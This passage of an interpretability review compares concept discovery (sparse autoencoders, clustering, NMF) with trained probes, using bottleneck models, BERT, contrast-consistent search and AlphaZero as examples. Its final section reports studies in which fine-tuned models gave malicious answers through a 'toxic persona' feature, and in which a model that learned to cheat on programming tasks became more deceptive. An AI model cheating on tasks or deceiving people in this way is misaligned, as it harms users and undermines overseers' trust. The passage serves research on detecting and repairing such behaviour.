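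### Why a good bottleneck doesn't explain the original model

A new bottleneck model can be accurate without relying on the same concepts as the original. In all these studies, the final layer was trained on the true labels, not the original model's predictions. Like a flexible recovery function, it can use information that the original model encodes but doesn't use. It might also leave out a shortcut that the original uses, because other concepts on the list predict the labels better. For the models built on CLIP, there was no original ImageNet classifier to explain, because CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions.

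Leakage can make the result even less informative. The detector-based method in the tables originally labelled each concept only in pictures of the classes it was assigned to. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random words, this version came close to the original classifier's accuracy using only one or two concepts per prediction. If a word has positive labels only in pictures of one species, learning the word is almost the same as learning the species. They therefore used a version that labels every concept in all pictures. Even their own concepts beat random words only when predictions used few of them, and the advantage disappeared at about ten.

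To study the original model, it is better to measure completeness and to intervene, because both use the model's own second stage.

### Granularity, overlap and concepts without names

Rao and colleagues found two SAE units that were both named "bridge". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the dictionary, each unit got the matching name. When they instead removed "bridge" without adding anything, the names became "Prague" and "Lisbon", cities known for these kinds of bridges. The units stayed the same, but the dictionary determined how specific their concepts seemed.

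How detailed the probed concepts should be depends on the model's behaviour. If replacing an arch bridge with a suspension bridge never changes the prediction, one probe for "bridge" is enough; otherwise, a single probe would hide the difference. A search for concepts can also be too coarse for the task. The SAE in *Discover-then-Name* learned from general web pictures, and Rao and colleagues found no highly specific concepts in it, such as the body parts of birds. This may help explain its poor result on birds above.

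Different vocabularies can also divide the same information in different ways. Rocchi and colleagues predicted the concept scores of bottleneck models from all of an SAE's scores together. On ImageNet, the SAE's scores explained 71% to 77% of the variance, compared with 20% to 32% for an SAE with random weights. But when they matched each SAE unit to its closest concept and compared the 20 most active on each picture, the two lists had little in common (an F1 score of 0.14 to 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). A human concept can therefore be easy to recover from several units together even if no single unit matches it.

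It seems safe to merge concepts whose names mean almost the same thing, as De Santis and colleagues did. Gong and colleagues add a concept only if its text vector can't be produced exactly by combining those of the other concepts. That is a weak test for duplicates, because "scarlet" and "crimson" would pass it. But concepts that merely occur together should both stay on the list. If striped animals usually stand on grass, the researcher needs labels for both stripes and grass to check which of them a probe has learned.

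Examples can replace a concept's name, as with AlphaZero's concepts. Schrodi and colleagues represent concepts by the picture crops that activate them most, because GPT-4o's descriptions were often poor, especially for abstract concepts. But the examples need to have something in common. Rao and colleagues asked 22 people about sets of pictures, and the sets for units whose directions were furthest from any word in the dictionary often seemed to have no common theme. If people can't agree on which new inputs belong with the examples, nobody can label a probe dataset for the concept.

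### Criteria for keeping a concept

These results suggest five tests for each candidate:

- Presence in the data: some inputs contain the concept and others don't. "Warm to the touch" fails this test.
- Learnability: a probe can detect the concept in new inputs and beats a suitable control. Ramaswamy and colleagues would keep only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, but that would remove toilets from the list for bathrooms.
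- Effect on predictions: changing or removing the concept affects the output more than an unrelated change does.
- Added coverage: the concept raises completeness when the other concepts are already on the list, and by more than a random direction would.
- Clarity: two people who read the description, or see the examples, label new inputs in the same way.

The comparison with random directions matters because some measures of coverage give random directions higher scores. When Rocchi and colleagues rebuilt the bottleneck models' concept vectors from SAE vectors for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the trained SAE covered 17% and a random SAE covered 87%.

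A concept shouldn't have to pass every test. A rare concept adds little coverage but may be decisive where it occurs, so the researcher should measure its effect on the inputs that contain it and keep it if the effect is large. An unclear concept with a large effect is also worth keeping, because it may be a shortcut that nobody has recognised yet.

Choosing concepts by their relevance to the subject is risky when the aim is to find a model's faults. Gong and colleagues had a language model give low scores to shortcuts, including descriptions of the background. This makes sense for building a new classifier that ignores backgrounds, but it would hide an existing classifier's reliance on them.

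An experiment by Rao and colleagues shows what such a filter could remove. They trained a bottleneck model to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures that always showed landbirds over land and waterbirds over water. The model used five concepts for each class, including "forest" for landbirds and "beach" for waterbirds. When they removed the concepts that weren't birds, accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 71.3% to 86.6%.

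## How can discovery and probing be combined?

An ordinary probe requires a complete list of labels in advance, while a search for concepts returns groups that the researcher still has to name. A researcher can combine the two by giving a probe one broad label and having it divide the examples into finer categories, or by using a search to find a candidate concept and then building an ordinary probe for it.

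### A probe that forms its own categories

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, used a broad label in a method they call latent subclass learning. In one experiment, the labels showed whether a phrase names an entity, but not whether the entity is a person, a place or a date. An ordinary probe would compute one score for "entity". Theirs computes a score sᵢ = wᵢ·h(x) for each of N unnamed subclasses and combines them into one probability:

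p(x) = σ(log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)))

Suppose there are three subclasses with scores of 2, −1 and 0. The sum inside the logarithm, S, is 7.39 + 0.37 + 1 = 8.76. Because σ(log S) = S/(1 + S), the probability that the phrase names an entity is 8.76/9.76, or about 0.90. The first subclass contributes 84% of the sum, so the phrase goes into that subclass.

Nothing in this formula stops the probe from putting every phrase in the same subclass. Michael and colleagues therefore added two penalties based on entropy, H, which is 0 when one subclass has all the probability and log N when all N are equally likely:

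- Spread penalty: log N − H(subclass probabilities averaged over many phrases). This is high if the probe uses only a few subclasses.
- Hesitation penalty: the average of H(subclass probabilities for a single phrase). This is high if the probe can't decide where phrases belong.

With two subclasses, a probe that gives every phrase a 50% chance of each has no spread penalty but a hesitation penalty of log 2, or 0.69. These values are swapped for a probe that confidently puts every phrase in the same subclass. Both penalties are zero only if the probe confidently puts half of the phrases in each subclass.

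The results for BERT, with 32 subclasses available, show why the method needs both discovery and probing. F1 measures agreement with the labelled entity types. Putting all the entities in one group would score 0.23, and an ordinary probe trained on the types scored 0.87.

| Penalties | Subclasses in effective use | Subclasses the probe hesitates between | Agreement with labelled types | Accuracy on "entity" |
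|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | 1.45 | 0.41 | 96% |
| Spread | 4.78 | 31.23 | 0.27 | 96% |
| Hesitation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 93% |
| Both | 7.00 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 88% |

Michael and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties by how well the subclasses agreed with the labelled types, so the search wasn't completely blind to the answer. But the probe never saw the types, and it still found some of them. In the main experiment, BERT and the older model ELMo both had an overall agreement of 0.50, compared with 0.26 for BERT's word vectors without any context. They differed in which types they separated:

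| Labelled type | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ELMo's subclasses separated people from other entities, while BERT's grouped people with places and nationalities. BERT does encode the difference, since an ordinary probe could read the types well, but the difference is less prominent in its activations. Michael and colleagues suggest this may be because BERT splits rare words, including many names, into pieces. They describe the method as good at avoiding false positives but likely to miss structure that is there.

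The probe also found distinctions that the labels lacked. For both BERT and ELMo, it separated numbers up to about seven from larger ones and grouped the small ones with ordinals such as "third". It divided the roles that phrases play in a sentence into the equivalent of about 19 subclasses for BERT and 22 for ELMo, compared with the equivalent of about nine in the labels. These distinctions would be reasonable candidates for new probes.

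One could apply this to the film-review classifier by using its own predictions as the broad label. The subclasses of "predicted positive" might separate praise for the acting from mentions of a favoured director. They would still show only what the classifier encodes, and its last layers may encode little beyond "positive", leaving little to separate.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues published in 2023, does without even the broad label. It looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The researcher turns each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and trains a probe to minimise the average of

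[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's outputs for the two statements. The first term is zero if the outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The other term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, someone still has to construct data with clear positive and negative cases.

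However, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that arbitrary features share this structure with truth. Suppose half the questions mention a certain director. A flexible probe could output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when the director appears, and the reverse when he doesn't. Its two outputs for each question always add up to 1 and are always confident, so the loss is zero, even though they don't depend on the right answer.

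Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments in which this method and similar ones learned a prominent feature other than what the model knows. They conclude that the methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations. They expect related problems to persist in future methods, for example in distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

This is a strong objection to calling the result "knowledge", but it matters less if the researcher is looking for candidates to probe, because a direction that represents the director would be a useful discovery. It is a mistake to name the direction before checking which examples it separates.

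### From a discovered concept to an ordinary probe

The other way to combine the methods is to use the search only to get a concept's name or some examples of it. Peng and colleagues note in their position paper that once researchers have identified a concept, they can label the data for it directly and stop using the feature that suggested it. An unreliable feature then does less harm, because researchers can use the labels to find its mistakes.

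Take the jerseys that ACE found for the class "basketball". The example below is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

1. **Discover.** Run the search several times and keep the jersey cluster if it comes back.
2. **Name.** Use blind naming, as described earlier, and test each name on new pictures. Suppose that "sports jersey" does better than "athlete" or "number on cloth".
3. **Label fresh examples.** Collect 200 pictures for each combination of jersey or no jersey and basketball scene or other scene.
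4. **Train a probe.** Compare several layers, and test the probe on a sport that was not in its training data, such as cycling.
5. **Intervene.** Change the jerseys in the pictures, then remove the probe's direction from the activations, with suitable controls for both.
6. **Search what remains.** Look for concepts that explain the predictions that jerseys don't.

The third step needs jerseys both inside and outside basketball scenes because the discovered examples all come from one class. Suppose one unit responds to jerseys and another to indoor courts. The discovered jerseys have average activations of (1, 1) and random pictures have (0, 0), so the difference is (1, 1). A jersey on a football pitch, with activations (1, 0), would then get the same score as an empty court, with activations (0, 1). In the balanced dataset, the averages are (1, 0.5) with jerseys and (0, 0.5) without them.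 The difference is (1, 0), so the court doesn't affect the score.

The intervention also needs both kinds of scene. Suppose an image editor replaces the jerseys with plain shirts, or changes the players' shoes as a control. The average probability of "basketball" might be:

| Scene | Original | Plain shirts | Different shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Football | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

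The classifier relies considerably on the jerseys in basketball scenes, where the odds of "basketball" fall by about 70%. In football scenes, the change looks negligible, but the odds still fall by half. So the classifier responds to jerseys in both kinds of scene, although they rarely decide the prediction unless other evidence also points to basketball. A researcher who looked only at changed predictions in football scenes would have missed that response.

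If changing the shirts affects the classifier's output but removing the probe's direction doesn't, the probe may have found the wrong direction, or the classifier may get the same information another way. If only removing the direction affects the output, the direction probably encodes something other than jerseys.

As a last step, the researcher could run the search again on the edited pictures that the classifier still recognises as basketball. Jerseys can't come up this time, so the search might return the polished floor or the hoop. Each new candidate goes through the same steps. Alternatively, *ELUDE* fits the labelled concepts first and then examines what they don't explain, which requires no image editing.

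### Which layer to probe

A search may find a concept in one layer when a probe could read it better in another. In *Concept Probing*, Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) choose the layer automatically, based on how informative its activations are about the concept and how regular they are. Regularity matters because a concept can be fully present in a layer but so scattered that a simple probe would need many examples to learn it. They report testing the method on a range of models and datasets.

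*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) objects to probing every layer and reporting the best one, because the highest score may only show where the positive and negative examples differ most in superficial ways, such as their wording. The paper instead follows the concept's direction from layer to layer and chooses a layer based on where the direction settles. A direction for wording could also settle, so this check isn't enough on its own, and balancing the examples is the better remedy.

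The best layer for a probe may be a poor one for an intervention. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), which studies models that recognise individual animals, used layer 9 because changing the activations there gave the best balance between a strong effect and little damage to the model's performance. For the jersey example, it makes sense to record both the probe's accuracy and the effect of removal at every layer, since they measure different things.

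### Why train a probe if discovery already gives a direction?

Training a probe can still help when a cluster's average or an SAE unit already gives a concept vector. Clustering and SAEs find directions that group or rebuild activations, which isn't the same as detecting the concept accurately.

Suppose a layer has activations (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the picture contains a jersey and 0 if it doesn't, and n depends on its brightness. On average, pictures with jerseys differ from the others by (1, 0). Projecting onto that direction gives the score c + n, so a bright picture without a jersey (c = 0, n = 2) scores higher than a dark one with a jersey (c = 1, n = 0). A trained probe can learn the direction (1, −1), which subtracts n and gives exactly c.

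*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* found a difference of this kind. Two types of trained linear probe detected an animal's sex about equally well across layers, but the difference between the average activations of males and females did substantially worse, with an AUROC of at most 0.77. Directions from clusters are also averages and could have the same weakness, although the experiment didn't test discovered directions because its averages came from labelled animals.

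The average difference is better than the trained probe for imitating the effect of a jersey, even though it is the poorer detector. In the example, adding a jersey changes the activations by (1, 0), which is the average difference, rather than by (1, −1), the probe's direction. It therefore makes sense to keep and test both directions.

The labels also let us measure the probe's error rate. They can show that the name was wrong, that the concept is spread over several units, or that a unit for jerseys doesn't activate on certain jerseys because of absorption. If the only question is whether the classifier relies on jerseys, changing the pictures can answer it without a probe. The probe is needed to find where the classifier encodes jerseys or to score new pictures with little compute.

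### Are sparse autoencoders better at finding concepts than at detecting them?

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. They were responding to a run of disappointing results, after which Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized SAE research.

One of these was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025), in which SAE-based classifiers did no better than ordinary ones. The classifiers used activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B for tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, the SAE also gave no advantage when there were few examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. One might have expected it to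 help in those conditions, because a few meaningful scores should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw activations.

SAEs did worse in Wu and colleagues' test with 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including a linear classifier on the activations and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than SAEs did. Prompting and further training were also better than an SAE at making a model's answers include a given concept.

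Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to an SAE's scores containing less information than the activations. This is plausible, since no SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly. But it isn't a complete explanation, because a probe needs only the information about one concept, and an SAE might preserve that while losing other information.

Some controlled evidence also supports the positive side of their argument. Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with methods that skip the SAE, ask a language model directly, or use topics or short phrases. The SAE produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and people rated them as more helpful. Lindsey and colleagues found that after a language model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", it already had an active unit for "rabbit", the word that would end the next line. Few researchers would have thought to probe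 for "rabbit" at that point. The team then intervened to check that the model was planning its rhyme.

However, the evidence on detection and the evidence on discovery compare SAEs with different alternatives. In detection, the alternative is a probe trained on labels, which isn't an option in discovery because nobody has supplied the labels. The evidence therefore supports using an SAE before a probe, but it doesn't show that SAEs are better than clustering or NMF at finding concepts. Peng and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs will become useful for known concepts, and they mention some increasingly positive results.

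*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) is one exception. Classifiers built on SAE features were more accurate than classifiers built on the original activations when tested on images that differed from the training data. But the SAEs had been trained on ImageNet, and the paper speculates that this made the classes easier to fit. A fairer test would give the classifiers built on the original activations equivalent preparation.

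*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) is less favourable to either method. It reports that both linear probes and SAEs can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts if the layer has fewer dimensions than there are concepts. To see how this happens to a probe, suppose that a layer with two units represents "jersey" as (1, 0), "crowd" as (0.8, 0.6) and "grass" as (0, 1), and that the probe subtracts the second activation and 0.2 from the first:

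| Picture | Activations | Probe's score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey and crowd (in training) | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | Yes |
| Crowd and grass (in training) | (0.8, 1.6) | −1.0 | Yes |
| Jersey and grass (new) | (1, 1) | −0.2 | No |

The probe correctly classifies every combination it was trained on but misses the jersey on grass. In this case, adding such pictures to the training data would fix the problem, because a probe that adds 0.4 instead of subtracting 0.2 gets all three right. This is another reason to label jerseys outside basketball. The paper instead recommends sparse coding, which searches for the best small set of concepts for each input rather than computing the scores in one step. With real language models, where nobody knows the true concepts, the paper could test only whether sparse coding remains practical and brings any benefit at scale.

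### AlphaZero: probes first, factors later

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used both discovery and probing on AlphaZero, the chess program whose concepts Schut and colleagues later taught to grandmasters. For the probes, they took concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. They trained sparse linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. As controls, they trained some probes on the network's input and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

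Probes could read many human concepts from AlphaZero's activations. From the tenth of its 20 blocks onwards, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score, provided AlphaZero had trained for at least 64,000 steps. Threats and the difference in the number of pieces were easiest to read in early blocks, and the probes' accuracy fell sharply in later blocks. Probing only the last block would therefore have missed how readable these concepts were earlier in the network. The network may use this information and then discard it, or encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

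Probes can also help with discovery if someone examines what their errors have in common. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions in which the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 cases where its prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. They explain that Stockfish searches further during an exchange of pieces, so its evaluation function needn't account for the coming capture, whereas AlphaZero's network has to. This was the first combination of concept, block and training step they tried, so they hadn't picked it for its result.

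McGrath and colleagues then used NMF because they recognised that their list could overlook concepts and bias their picture of the network. They extracted 36 factors from each block, 720 in total. Some factors from early blocks were easy to interpret. One showed diagonal moves of up to three squares, and another, in the third block, showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. But most factors from later blocks remained unexplained.

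The researchers didn't use the factorisation to choose which concepts to probe, for example by turning a new factor into a labelled concept. The factorisation helped to explain the earlier finding that probes for threats become more accurate over several blocks, because AlphaZero computes long moves over the same blocks. The researchers didn't claim that AlphaZero relies on the concepts their probes could detect. They point out that it is difficult to change one chess concept without changing others. For example, moving a pinned queen also puts the king in check.

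*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) later tested discovered features with a probe. Poupart trained an SAE on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and divided the SAE's units into two groups. One group was meant to represent what good and bad continuations from a position have in common, and the other how they differ. He found units that seemed to respond to a king's safety and to threats from a rook, but he chose these examples by hand.

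A probe that had to tell good continuations from bad ones had an F1 score of 0.566 with the "distinguishing" units and 0.537 with the "common" ones. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if half of the continuations were good. The units may have recognisable meanings, but there is little evidence that they capture what makes a plan good, and the examples would have looked more convincing without the probe.

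### Persona features: discovery that changed the tests

OpenAI's work on "emergent misalignment" is a better example of discovery affecting later tests. Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on examples of insecure computer code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, observed the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They looked for the cause as follows:

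1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million units on the middle layer of the model.
2. Record each unit's average activation on 44 test questions, before and after the harmful training.
3. Take the 1,000 units whose activations increased the most.
4. Add each unit's concept vector to the original model's activations and measure how often its answers become malicious. Subtract it from the retrained models' activations and see whether they improve.
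5. Interpret the ten units with the strongest effects by looking at the texts that activate them most.

The strongest unit responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. A reasonable explanation is that the model had learned to imitate such characters from its original training data. These characters would give bad advice about cars, so training on it strengthens the whole character. Separate evidence comes from some reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for bad answers, where a "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning.

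Wang and colleagues began with a single score for malicious answers, but the variety of units they found led them to use a broader set of questions and measure several kinds of bad behaviour separately. This showed a difference they could not have seen with the single score. Strengthening the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm units did produce factual errors.

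The toxic persona unit also worked as an early warning. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the malicious-answer score stayed at zero until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The unit was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero for malicious answers too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

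Wang and colleagues report that the change in this unit's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. This is less convincing than their results with 5% bad examples and with the cheating model, because they had ranked the units by how much their activation increased in some of the same models. They also say, from experience rather than a measured comparison, that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods. It would be useful to train an ordinary probe on the same models and see whether it gives an earlier warning or fewer false alarms than this unit does.

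The researchers acknowledge that the study also started with an advantage, because they already knew about the bad behaviour and had questions that reliably produced it. When they ranked the units using only the training examples, without those questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm units were still among the top 100. Someone could read 100 descriptions and become suspicious, but they would still need to know which behaviour to measure in order to test the units' effects.

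In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* extended the search to the units whose activations had fallen the most. Many of them responded to explanations and advice. The unit with the largest drop was especially active at the start of the assistant's answers, and restoring it brought malicious answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the units that worked best for repairing a model had only a limited ability to corrupt the original one. A probe for "toxic persona" would not have revealed these drops in activation.

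Later researchers have started to use the discovered concepts as a checklist. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares models in the same way and ranks the units, but then selects some by hand. Following the earlier work, it favors units whose descriptions mention concepts such as harmful content, manipulation or a mocking tone, as well as suppressed units for refusal or empathy. This is an efficient way to study a known problem, but it brings back the weakness of a fixed vocabulary. For example, if another model became misaligned by growing more flattering, the comparison might find the right unit but the manual selection might discard it. Keeping a few units with large effects, whatever their descriptions, would reduce that risk.
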